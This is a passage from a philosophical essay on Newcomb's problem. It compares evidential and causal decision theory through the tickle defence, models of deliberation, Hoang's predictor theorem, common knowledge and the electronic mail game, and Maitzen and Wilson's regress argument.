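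The premise about the decision rule is more plausible for smoking than for Newcomb's problem. A gene could easily work through a taste for cigarettes. But nearly everyone who faces the two boxes wants money and believes the same things about the payoffs, so one-boxers and two-boxers may differ mainly in which argument persuades them, and a good predictor would look for that difference. Khan quotes Eells's answer that the agent believes whatever made him rational, such as his training and genetic make-up, will overwhelm the common cause. However, the predictor might have examined that training to make the prediction.

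An agent who knows his own rule can avoid this objection if he also knows the predictor's method. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every follower of EDT. An agent who knows this and knows that he follows EDT can infer that his box is full. EDT then tells him to take both boxes, so the predictor is wrong about him. The predictor can be accurate about followers of EDT who know its method only if it uses something about them that they don't know.

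Some philosophers define the problem in a way that rules out the tickle defence. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, James Joyce requires the agent to be certain that he will perform an act if and only if his brain was earlier in a corresponding state, with which the prediction correlates. Then δ is 1, unless the agent already knows which state his brain was in. Horgan's construal, as thiagovscoelho presents it, has a similar effect, because it requires the agent to know that he will probably act as predicted. The trait the predictor detected must therefore govern his choice in this problem, after he has deliberated, and not just his general habits.

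José Luis Bermúdez doubts that a real agent would be in this position. According to Gallow, Bermúdez thinks that people in realistic cases can get all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose, so they learn nothing more about it from their choice. Eells used this kind of reasoning to defend EDT, but Bermúdez concludes from it that nobody faces a Newcomb problem, which he defines as a case where EDT and CDT disagree. But the predictors that Neal thinks someone could build only need to be slightly better than chance, so Bermúdez needs the strong claim that the predictor has almost no relevant information that the agent lacks.

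Reuben Stern, whose view Gallow also reports, suggests another way for a to equal b. He thinks people who choose as practical rationality requires should regard their choices as unpredictable, and so regard themselves as exceptions to the predictor's record. At Nozick's stakes, EDT would again recommend two-boxing only if the agent were nearly certain of being an exception.

If the predictor can foresee the act directly, as with a crystal ball, there may be no common cause for the agent to detect. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help for a similar reason. A blackmailer who predicts accurately writes to Eve, a follower of EDT, only if either her house has termites or she will pay him, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, so she pays. She does so even if she knows her own beliefs and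 desires perfectly, because the letter connects the termites with what she does, whatever her reasons.

### How deliberation changes a and b

A predictor that works from the agent's character might also foresee how he will deliberate. What the agent knows about himself at the start may then not be enough to screen off his act from the prediction. Jeffrey thought that an agent should use the probabilities he has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those he started with.

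In *Decision*, Jeffrey explains why a and b would change. In an ordinary decision, the probability of an effect given an act stays the same as the agent becomes more confident that he will perform the act. Jeffrey calls this rigidity. In Newcomb's problem, a "deep state" of the agent influences both the act and the prediction, and the probabilities that stay constant are those of the act and the prediction given this state. As the agent learns more about the state, a and b change.

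Jeffrey illustrates this with an urn that contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in unknown proportions. One draw determines the agent's choice and another the prediction. If the agent begins by thinking every proportion equally likely, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3. As he deliberates, he becomes more and more confident that nearly all the tickets are of one kind. Jeffrey represents the progress of this deliberation by a number t, and his formulas give

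a − b = 1/(t + 3).

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing until t reaches 997 and two-boxing after that. Jeffrey notes that if t counts thousandths of a minute, the agent comes to prefer two-boxing after a minute, when he is 99.9 percent sure what he will draw. If he has been leaning toward one-boxing, he starts to prefer two-boxing when he is almost certain that he won't do it.

Jeffrey once accepted two-boxing as the solution, but here he argues that Newcomb problems are ill-posed as decision problems. If the description fixes both the probabilities of the prediction given the choice and those of the choice given the prediction, it also fixes how likely the agent is to make each choice. If the probability of a match is 0.9 in every case, for example, he must be equally likely to one-box and to two-box, and deliberation can't change that without changing one of the stipulated probabilities.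 This doesn't apply to versions that give only a and b. Jeffrey also thinks that an agent whose deep state has already settled his choice is ignorant of what he will do rather than undecided.

Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a continuous process, and his results were bad for the tickle defence. In his model, which Huttegger describes in detail, the agent becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Skyrms also assumed that the difference between a and b shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent who follows EDT will then lean further toward one-boxing until a − b falls to 0.001, where the two acts have equal expected value and he stops. If a − b is 0.98 when he is undecided and shrinks in proportion to the product of his probabilities for the two acts, he stops with about a 1 in 3,900 chance of two-boxing.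 In Skyrms's words, he is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent becomes certain that he will two-box only if he is nearly certain of it at the start.

Eells responds that agents also feel an urgency to act, which drives them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates isn't part of the preferences EDT uses, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory.

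Huttegger changes Skyrms's other assumption. In his model, a and b approach each other as the agent keeps thinking, regardless of how likely he is to make either choice. He may lean toward one-boxing at first, but he doesn't stop when the two acts are equally good, because he is still learning about himself. Suppose a − b starts at 0.98 and halves with every minute of thought. After about ten minutes it falls below 0.001, and from then on he grows more inclined to two-box until he is certain he will. In one version of the model, he also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty whatever he does. His choice then agrees with both EDT and CDT, and he expects to leave with $1,000.

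The main question is whether a and b would approach each other. Huttegger assumes that deliberation gradually gives the agent all the information that his act would give. He grants that this fails if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent makes decisions. Huttegger doesn't think such an agent is necessarily irrational, but says that the agent doesn't regard himself as acting with "integrity", meaning purely on his beliefs, his desires and a decision rule he endorses. Huttegger considers agents with integrity the most natural setting for decision theory, and claims a reconciliation only for them and for others whose a and b come close enough.

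Even for agents with integrity, EDT and CDT don't agree about every problem. Khan confirms that how a and b become equal makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better once they are equal. But it does matter in Death in Damascus, where a person must choose between two cities and Death has probably predicted which. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* makes a related objection, that Eells's argument can fail when the right act isn't better in every state of the world. Two-boxing is better in every state, so the objection applies to the claim that EDT and CDT agree in general, not to the argument about Newcomb's problem.

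The agent can't tell from the predictor's track record whether he is in Huttegger's exceptional case, because the predictor could have been right about people who, by the time they chose, could have predicted their own choices equally well. He also needs an opinion about how much the predictor knows that he doesn't.

### A predictor with more data than the agent

Hoang's theorem shows how much more a Bayesian predictor must know than the agent. The agent, Alice, isn't certain what she will do. She believes that the predictor shares her prior and has all of her data, and possibly more. The predictor calculates a probability ω that she will one-box, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to fill the box, so that it does so with probability ω.

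Let p be Alice's own probability that she will one-box. She doesn't know ω, but if she learned it she would adopt it as her own probability, because the predictor has everything she has and reasons as she does. Her average estimate of ω is therefore p, and so is her probability that the box is full. Let σ² be the variance of ω, which measures how far she thinks the predictor's figure might be from hers. Hoang proves that

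a = p + σ²/p and b = p − σ²/(1 − p),

from which it follows that

a − b = σ²/(p(1 − p)).

One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if and only if this ratio is at least S/L. Its denominator is the variance of Alice's choice as she sees it, so the ratio is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. At Nozick's stakes, EDT recommends two-boxing only if she thinks this share is below 0.1%. The formula also gives the initial gap of 1/3 in Jeffrey's urn example, where every proportion is equally likely, so p is 1/2 and σ² is 1/12.

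Suppose p is 0.5 and Alice thinks the predictor's figure is equally likely to be a little higher or a little lower.

| Predictor's figure ω | a − b | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exactly | 0 | Two boxes |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | Two boxes |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0.0016 | One box |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | One box |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.64 | One box |

Nozick's predictor makes a definite forecast instead of tossing a coin. If Alice's predictor filled the box whenever ω was above 0.5, even the figures 0.49 and 0.51 would make a − b equal to 0.02, and one-boxing would be the evidential choice.

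If the predictor has no extra data, σ² is zero and EDT recommends two-boxing at any stakes. If Alice thinks the predictor is close to omniscient about her, a − b is close to 1. This holds even if she is already 99.9 percent sure of her choice, as long as the predictor is much less uncertain than she is. In the urn and in Skyrms's model, by contrast, near-certainty about the choice is enough to make a and b nearly equal.

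Two players who know themselves equally well and both follow EDT could therefore choose differently, because one thinks that the predictor has only her diary and the other thinks that it has also studied thousands of similar people. Hoang gives the example of a philosopher who has posed the problem to generations of students and may have become very good at predicting their intuitions.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where Alice and the predictor each know things the other doesn't. Hoang expects the same general pattern there but doesn't prove it. If Alice has all of the predictor's data, she can work out ω herself, and EDT recommends two-boxing as long as she thinks the coin toss is independent of her choice.

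### Looking into the box first

EDT recommends two-boxing to an agent who sees what is in the opaque box, even if he has no self-knowledge. But a glimpse has to be very clear to have this effect. Suppose the predictor's reliability is 0.99 and a friend peeks into the box and tells the agent that it is full. If the friend is right 99 percent of the time, whatever the agent chooses, then a is about 0.9999 but b is only 0.5, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. It would recommend two-boxing only if the friend were wrong less than about once in 99,000 times.

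A follower of EDT might pay to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box unless he pays them $1. The predictor has predicted both whether he will pay and how many boxes he will take. The agent knows that if he learns the contents, he will take both boxes whatever they are, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If he pays to stay ignorant, he will one-box and probably find the million.

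With a reliability of 0.99, paying has an expected value of $989,999 and not paying $11,000, so EDT recommends paying to avoid the information. It would do so at any price below $979,000. CDT recommends keeping the dollar, since the information can't change what is in the box and a causal agent will take both boxes anyway.

Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be troublesome for EDT, but they also see a defence of it. The agent is paying to stop his later self from making a choice that he now considers worse. If he could commit to one-boxing whatever he learned, he would do that instead. The tickle defence would remove his reason to pay. An agent whose self-knowledge had already made a equal to b would take both boxes with or without the information, so ignorance would be worth nothing to him unless paying was itself evidence about the prediction.

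Isaacs and Levinstein use a case they call Torture to show that EDT can recommend paying to manage bad news even when no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision each time he sees red.

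If John doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 percent sure that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the light he sees might be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence. In the version Isaacs and Levinstein calculate, his probability of torture if he pays is about 0.867. Under EDT he should pay, even though paying has no effect on the coin. They point out that the tickle defence can't help here, because the evidence comes from what John does when he sees red, and no belief or desire he detects beforehand screens it off.

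## Whether the paradox needs common knowledge

In Nozick's 1974 version, the agent knows the facts of the case, the predictor knows that he knows them, and so on without end. An agent could trust the predictor's skill and honesty but still doubt one of these steps. For example, he might have overheard the rules through a closed door and wonder whether the predictor realizes that he knows them. Like doubts about the rules, this doubt matters to EDT only if it changes a or b.

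### Mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that nobody else does. If one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on. A fact is mutual knowledge at the first level if everyone in the group knows it, and at each higher level if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge at the level below. It is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge at every level. Nozick had described the idea in his 1963 doctoral dissertation but didn't develop it.

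The higher levels can affect what people do. Suppose two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that somebody is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realizes that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. They can reason this way because each learned from the announcement that the other knew somebody was messy.

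In Newcomb's problem, the series alternates between the agent and the predictor.

| Level | What holds | What could happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent knows the rules | He sees no reason to leave $1,000 behind |
| 2 | The predictor knows that he knows them | It expects him to take both boxes out of ignorance |
| 3 | The agent knows that the predictor knows this | He suspects that the predictor made that mistake |
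| 4 | The predictor knows that level 3 holds | It expects him to take both boxes because of his suspicion |

Robert Aumann precisely defined common knowledge in 1976 using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Two worlds are linked if somebody can't tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge in a world if it is true in every world you can get to from there by following a chain of links.

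Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, the organizer tells the agent the rules while the predictor listens. In the second, the organizer tells him while the predictor is out of the room, and in the third the organizer forgets to tell him. The agent can't tell whether the predictor was listening, and a predictor who was out of the room can't tell whether the agent has heard the rules. In the first world, both know that the agent has heard the rules. But the agent can't rule out the second world, where the predictor would consider the third one possible. Since the agent hasn't heard the rules in the third world, it isn't common knowledge in the first that he has.

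David Lewis had proposed a different definition, with finitely many conditions, in *Convention* (1969). It starts from a public event, such as the organizer reading the rules aloud to both parties. Everyone must have reason to believe that the reading took place. The reading must also give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe this, and it must indicate to everyone what the rules are. If people know that they share standards of reasoning, the endless series follows, as a series of reasons to believe rather than thoughts that anyone actually has. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his definition doesn't guarantee that what people commonly believe is true.

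### The two beliefs behind the conflict

EDT recommends one-boxing when a − b > S/L. CDT recommends two-boxing when k < S/L, where k is the agent's credence that his choice determines what is in the box. Given the two sums, the theories therefore disagree if the agent believes that his act is good enough evidence about the contents of the box but doesn't affect them. Neither belief is about what the predictor knows or what it thinks the agent knows.

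The paradox can arise even if the agent doesn't know the rules. Suppose he has never heard of a prediction, but knows that somebody sealed the boxes yesterday and that 95 percent of past one-boxers and 5 percent of past two-boxers found the million. If he expects the pattern to hold for him, a − b is 0.9. If he is sure he can't affect what is in a sealed box, k is zero. EDT and CDT then disagree, although even the first level in the table doesn't hold.

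Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, and none of them requires the predictor to know what the participants know. The predictor has to examine the participants, perhaps by measuring their height, weight and head size, and predict correctly often enough.

Neal also describes a case in which the second belief fails. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participants' thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, such a simulation would be conscious. A person deciding what to take then couldn't tell whether he was the real participant or the simulated one. If he were the simulated one, his decision would determine what went into the box. If he thinks the two equally likely and wants the real participant to have the money, his k is about 0.5, and CDT,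 like EDT, recommends one-boxing. His uncertainty here is about his own identity, which is unrelated to the levels in the table.

### Cases without a predictor

A smoker who thinks that a gene causes both smoking and cancer faces no predictor who could be wrong about what he knows. On Jeffrey's figures, his probability of cancer is about 0.068 higher if he continues to smoke than if he quits. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth 20 times as much to him as smoking, so that the equivalent of S/L is 0.05. EDT recommends quitting because 0.068 is greater than 0.05, while CDT recommends smoking because smoking doesn't cause the disease. The tickle defence might make the two probabilities equal, but it would do so because of what the smoker knows about himself.

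In Lewis's view, Newcomb's problem doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. It is enough that some process which could support a prediction determines whether the agent gets the million, and that the agent can't affect it. A computer could run the process and trigger a machine that puts the money in the box. People could also fill the box according to the outcome without thinking of it as a prediction. Lewis says it makes no difference to the agent's decision whether anyone forms beliefs about what the agent will do.

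For Lewis, the best process of this kind is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of his choice. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be another person, which makes Newcomb's problem a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Lewis's version, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines his thousand. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction. EDT recommends declining if a prisoner thinks they are even slightly more likely than not to choose alike, while CDT recommends taking the thousand.

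A prisoner doesn't need to know what his partner knows, although his opinion about it can affect his choice. A partner who hasn't heard that declining his thousand would make someone else a millionaire will probably take it, so his choice will be poor evidence of what a better-informed prisoner would do. This reduces a − b, as any other difference between the two prisoners might.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same. José Luis Bermúdez also rejects it, arguing that the beliefs that make Newcomb's problem puzzling conflict with those the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. They do conflict if the prisoners are certain to choose alike, since each would then regard only two of the four outcomes as possible. But EDT and CDT already disagree at a reliability just above 0.5005, where all four outcomes remain possible.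 Even if Lewis is wrong about the prisoners, the two theories still disagree in the gene and computer cases, where no predictor has any beliefs.

### A predictor who underestimates what the agent knows

Higher-level knowledge can matter if the predictor bases its forecast on what it thinks the agent knows. Suppose it thinks he hasn't heard the rules. It then expects him to take both boxes, since nearly anyone who saw no reason to leave $1,000 behind would take both, and it leaves the opaque box empty regardless of what he will actually do. If the agent is sure this has happened, a and b are both zero and EDT recommends two-boxing.

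If he only suspects that the predictor has made this mistake, let g be his credence that it has, and r the predictor's reliability otherwise. The mistake has the same effect as a rigged box that is always empty, so a − b is (1 − g)(2r − 1), provided that his choice is no evidence about whether the predictor made the mistake. With r = 0.99, the expected values are as follows.

| Credence g in the mistake | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
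|---|---|---|
| 0 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $495,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.9 | $99,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.99 | $9,900 | $1,100 |
| 0.999 | $990 | $1,010 |

EDT recommends two-boxing only if g is above about 0.999. An agent who merely wonders whether the predictor knows that he has heard the rules should one-box.

The same threshold applies to the opposite mistake. The predictor might wrongly think somebody has told the agent that a trapdoor will remove the million if he reaches for both boxes. It would then expect him to one-box, and would fill the opaque box whatever he actually chose. If the agent is sure of this, a and b are both 1, and EDT again recommends two-boxing, which now pays $1,001,000.

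EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent believes about the predictor, whether or not he is right. If the predictor has taken him for ignorant and he doesn't suspect this, he will one-box and get nothing. If he is wrongly sure that the predictor has taken him for ignorant, he will two-box. A predictor good enough to foresee this will have left the box empty, so the agent will probably think he was right.

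These cases can't arise if the problem stipulates how reliable the predictor is about this very choice. A predictor that expects two-boxing whatever the agent does has no chance of being right if he one-boxes, so the agent's a can't be higher than 1 − g. If his a is 0.99, his g must be 0.01 or less. He has already allowed for the mistake in arriving at a. Neal's conditions also rule out these cases, because they require that nothing the participant knows, including anything about the predictor's opinion of him, should change his probability that the prediction is right given his act.

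If a story gives only the predictor's track record, the predictor could still be wrong about what the agent knows. Suppose the predictor watched the organizer explain the rules to 1,000 past players and correctly predicted the choices of 990. An agent who overheard the rules by accident differs from all of these players in a way that could affect the prediction. In Nozick's version the agent can't have this worry, because the predictor knows that the agent knows the facts, and the agent knows that it does.

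### Small doubts have small effects

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the series of knowledge is complete. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

D = (a − b)L − S.

Suppose that some doubt changes a to a′ and b to b′, and that neither moves by more than ε. The new advantage D′ then differs from the old one by

D′ − D = [(a′ − a) − (b′ − b)]L.

Each of the two differences in the brackets lies between −ε and ε, so the advantage changes by at most 2εL.

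With r = 0.99, the advantage D is $979,000. If a and b each move by one percentage point in either direction, D falls by at most $20,000. EDT would recommend two-boxing only if a and b moved toward each other by about 49 percentage points each. Neal's definition allows for small changes of this kind. If R is the predictor's accuracy, the probability of a correct prediction can lie anywhere between R − ε and R + ε for some small ε.

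The result applies to doubts at every level. If the agent's credence that some failure of knowledge has occurred is at most g whichever act he chooses, then allowing for that failure can't change a or b by more than g, whatever its consequences. But a 1 percent doubt at each of 50 levels could add up to a 50 percent chance that knowledge fails at one or more of them. That would be enough to make EDT recommend two-boxing in the worst case, where any failure would lead the predictor to reward two-boxers.

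CDT's recommendation also changes gradually, but over a smaller range, since a k of 0.001 is enough to remove two-boxing's advantage. The two theories can still recommend different choices when the agent is quite unsure about the predictor's accuracy, but only if he is nearly certain that his choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

### The electronic mail game

In some games, being close to common knowledge is very different from having it. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who have to coordinate when only one of them knows which game they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a story about two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, who want to have dinner where their favorite chef is cooking. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49. Each friend gets 2 if they meet where he is cooking. A friend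 who goes to B alone loses 4, because parking there is very expensive, and every other outcome is worth 0.

Lizzi knows where the chef is. If he is at B, she e-mails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms the message, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

If Joanna receives nothing, she goes to A, because the chef is probably there. If Lizzi has sent a message and received no confirmation, either her message or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. She should go to B only if she is more than two-thirds sure of finding Joanna there, so she goes to A. If Joanna has received one message and no reply to her confirmation, she is equally unsure about Lizzi and also goes to A. The same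 argument applies after any finite number of messages. The friends could meet at B if it were common knowledge that the chef was there, but even after 17 confirmations they both go to A.

Rubinstein acknowledges that we wouldn't expect people to do this. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the mismatch to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to go to B irrationally, they can meet there after a finite number of messages.

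The same mail system would have much less effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor gets an e-mail when the organizer has told the agent the rules, that the two computers then exchange confirmations, and that each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. A predictor that receives nothing assumes the agent doesn't know the rules and leaves the box empty. An agent who has heard the rules but received no confirmation thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the predictor received nothing. If the predictor's reliability is otherwise 0.99, one-boxing is still worth about $493,000 to him and two-boxing about $6,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, so the predictor has no reason to expect a two-boxer at the next level up, and the argument fails at its first step.

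If the transparent box held $500,000, the argument could continue. An agent without a confirmation would then do better to take both boxes, which would be worth about $505,000. Suppose the predictor knows this and leaves the opaque box empty whenever it thinks the agent will more likely than not take both. If it has received the first message but no reply to its confirmation, it thinks the confirmation probably got lost, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent who received the confirmation but nothing after it has the same doubt one level higher, and also takes both boxes. This repeats at every level, so no finite number of confirmations would lead the agent to one-box. If it were common knowledge that the agent had heard the rules, and the predictor's reliability were 0.99, EDT would recommend one-boxing even at these stakes.

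This is consistent with the proof that small doubts have small effects. However many confirmations the agent has received, he still thinks there is about an even chance that his last message got lost. At the higher stakes, this keeps *a* below one half, whereas with common knowledge it would be 0.99. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how close he is to common knowledge.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, use probabilities instead. A person p-believes something if its probability, given what she knows, is at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. A shorter test uses p-evident events, which are events that everyone p-believes whenever they happen. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact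 whenever that event happens.

Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message with a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and Joanna's sends no confirmation. When the message arrives, Joanna is certain that it has, and Lizzi is 99 percent sure. Its arrival is therefore 0.99-evident, and it is common 0.99-belief that the chef is at B. If Lizzi expects Joanna to go to B when the message arrives, going there is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 to Lizzi. Joanna knows that Lizzi sent the message, so she can go to B too. They can thus coordinate even though Lizzi doesn't know whether Joanna has heard. Monderer and Samet prove that the two can do this when common p-belief is high enough.

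An agent in Newcomb's problem would also be better off with a single message and no confirmations. If he is 99 percent sure that the predictor knows he has heard the rules, and the predictor is otherwise 99 percent reliable, then a − b is about 0.970, compared with 0.98 if he were certain. His uncertainty reduces the advantage of one-boxing from $979,000 to $969,200.

### If the predictor has aims of its own

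Wolpert and Benford use an extension of game theory in which a participant with only one available strategy is a "Nature player" whose move is automatic. Nozick's predictor resembles a Nature player, since it follows a fixed rule. If the predictor is a player with its own aims, the agent has to consider what it wants and what it expects him to do.

Suppose the predictor only wants to be right. Two-boxing pays the agent $1,000 more whatever the forecast, so by the usual standard of game theory a rational agent takes both boxes. If the predictor knows the agent's payoffs and knows that he is rational in this sense, it will forecast two-boxing. If the agent knows that the predictor knows this, he can infer that the opaque box is empty. For him a and b are then both zero, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. Common knowledge of rationality therefore makes EDT and CDT agree, though only its first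 few levels are needed.

However, the usual standard of rationality in game theory already favors two-boxing. In the encyclopedia's definition of expected utility in a game, a player evaluates each of his own acts using the same probabilities for what the others will do. CDT treats the prediction in the same way. The encyclopedia calls a strategy rationalizable if a player could choose it without violating common knowledge of this kind of rationality. One-boxing isn't rationalizable, because no single set of probabilities for the prediction makes it the better act. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore not an independent argument for two-boxing.

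The conflict does not return if the players commonly know that the agent follows EDT and the predictor uses only this knowledge. As with Hoang's predictor when it has no extra data, the agent can work out the forecast for himself, so EDT recommends two-boxing. The paradox therefore depends on the predictor using something about the agent that he doesn't know.

A predictor's other aims could also make a and b equal. Suppose the predictor pays the million with its own money and values a correct forecast at $500,000. It will never fill the box, so an agent who knows this should take both boxes. If it valued a correct forecast at $2,000,000, it would fill the box only when it was more than 75 percent sure that the agent would one-box. An agent who doesn't know the predictor's aims can average over the possibilities. If he believes the predictor must follow Nozick's rule, he can ignore its aims.

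In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) uses game theory to decide between one-boxing and two-boxing. The paper accepts Lewis's identification of Newcomb's problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma and concludes that the agent should take both boxes if he plays once, but one box if the game repeats indefinitely. The advice for the repeated game depends on a choice's effect on later rounds. A one-boxer who accepts Lewis's identification would dispute the advice for a single game, which is the standard advice for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for the same reason he disputes two-boxing.

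Wolpert and Benford also argue that, because Fearful's and Realist's games are incompatible, dominance and expected utility don't conflict in Newcomb's scenario at all. Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, because it makes the choice and the prediction independent.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) distinguishes one-boxer rationality from two-boxer rationality. A player with two-boxer rationality, the kind game theorists usually assume, holds the prediction fixed when he considers choosing differently, so even a correct prediction could have been wrong. A player with one-boxer rationality thinks that if he had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that too. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) calls the first kind "Nashian", after John Nash, and develops the second for games in which the players' positions differ. If it is common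 knowledge that the agent has one-boxer rationality, he compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the opaque box, which the predictor has filled. If it is common knowledge that he has two-boxer rationality, he takes both boxes, and the predictor has left the opaque one empty.

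## Whether common knowledge of the setup is coherent

EDT and CDT conflict even without common knowledge, but Nozick's 1974 version of the problem includes it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in the position he describes. If the description makes no sense, EDT can't recommend either act.

### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. They consider three descriptions of the agent's circumstances when he chooses.

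In C1, the agent faces the two boxes but has no belief about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction. Maitzen and Wilson say that he should obviously take both, since he has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. (This assumes that he hasn't seen a record of who found the million.) C1 can't be Newcomb's problem, because the answer to Newcomb's problem isn't obvious.

In C2, he faces the boxes and believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes he will take. Maitzen and Wilson then ask, "take in which circumstances?" The prediction must be about C2, not C1, so it is a prediction of how many boxes he will take when he believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes he will take. But this longer description ends with the same words as the shorter one, so the question comes up again however often we expand the description. The full description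 would be infinitely long, so nobody could understand it.

They think we get C3 if we stop expanding. If "how many boxes you will take" meant "two boxes", the agent would believe the predictor had forecast two-boxing. He would infer the opaque box was empty and take both. Two-boxing would then be trivially right, and the problem wouldn't deserve the attention it has received.

Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players meet only once. Each player's payoff depends on whether the other cooperates, and Maitzen and Wilson hold that a rational player cooperates only if she believes the other will. So A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on. They exempt the repeated game, where a player can do well by cooperating first and then copying her opponent's last move, whatever she expects of him. Repeating Newcomb's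 problem doesn't help in the same way, because the regress is in its setup.

Maitzen and Wilson's regress is separate from the series of levels in common knowledge, because it would arise even if the predictor had no idea what the agent knows. They say in a note that it is unclear to them that the series of levels makes every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible.

The agent can avoid it by identifying the predicted act without describing his circumstances. If he will choose at noon, the prediction is about how many boxes he takes at noon, whatever he believes by then. C3 doesn't follow from this, even if he will take two boxes. Similarly, a person can know that a sealed letter names the winner of tomorrow's race without believing, of any particular horse, that the letter names it.

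Maitzen and Wilson consider C2 incomplete and complain that objectors often just repeat a version of it. But the noon version doesn't seem to leave anything out. Whether the forecast is right depends on what the agent does at noon, and anyone watching could check it.

### The four-state model

Maitzen and Wilson also consider an objector who drops the word "prediction" and says only that a is high and b is low. They doubt that anyone would have a good reason to hold these beliefs, while denying any influence on the box, without the story of the predictor. They point out that some people who sympathize with one-boxing have no sympathy for giving up smoking in the case of the gene. But they think that a regress arises even without the word. By the usual definition,

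a = P(full and one-box) / P(one-box),

so a is defined only if the agent gives one-boxing a positive probability. Maitzen and Wilson say that a rational agent will give it a probability of zero unless he already accepts that a is high. He can't accept that unless a is defined, and a isn't defined until one-boxing has a positive probability.

An explicit model can show whether these requirements conflict. It has four possible states, with the following probabilities.

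| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast one-boxing, box full** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **Forecast two-boxing, box empty** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The agent one-boxes with probability 0.5, so a = 0.495/0.5 = 0.99 and b = 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The predictor has followed its rule in all four states, and no chain of links leads outside them. The rule is therefore common knowledge on Aumann's definition, whatever the agent and the predictor can tell apart. If the agent can't tell any of the states apart before he chooses, his a is 0.99 in all of them, and that is common knowledge too.

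The setup is therefore consistent and has a short description. The model also meets both of Maitzen and Wilson's requirements, since one-boxing has a positive probability and a is high. The requirements depend on each other, but the agent can satisfy them together.

They could still object that the model doesn't explain how a rational agent would arrive at a probability of 0.5. The objection is fair, because an agent who gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and so has no value for a, is also consistent. To get from that position to the one in the model, he needs evidence that doesn't depend on his own choice, which the predictor's track record provides. Before he considers what he will do, he can learn that 99 percent of past one-boxers found the million.

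They could also say that using the table's labels assumes that someone understands what a forecast of one-boxing is about, which they deny. They compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false", in which each word makes sense but the whole arguably doesn't. However, calling the Liar either true or false leads to a contradiction, and nothing in the table does.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

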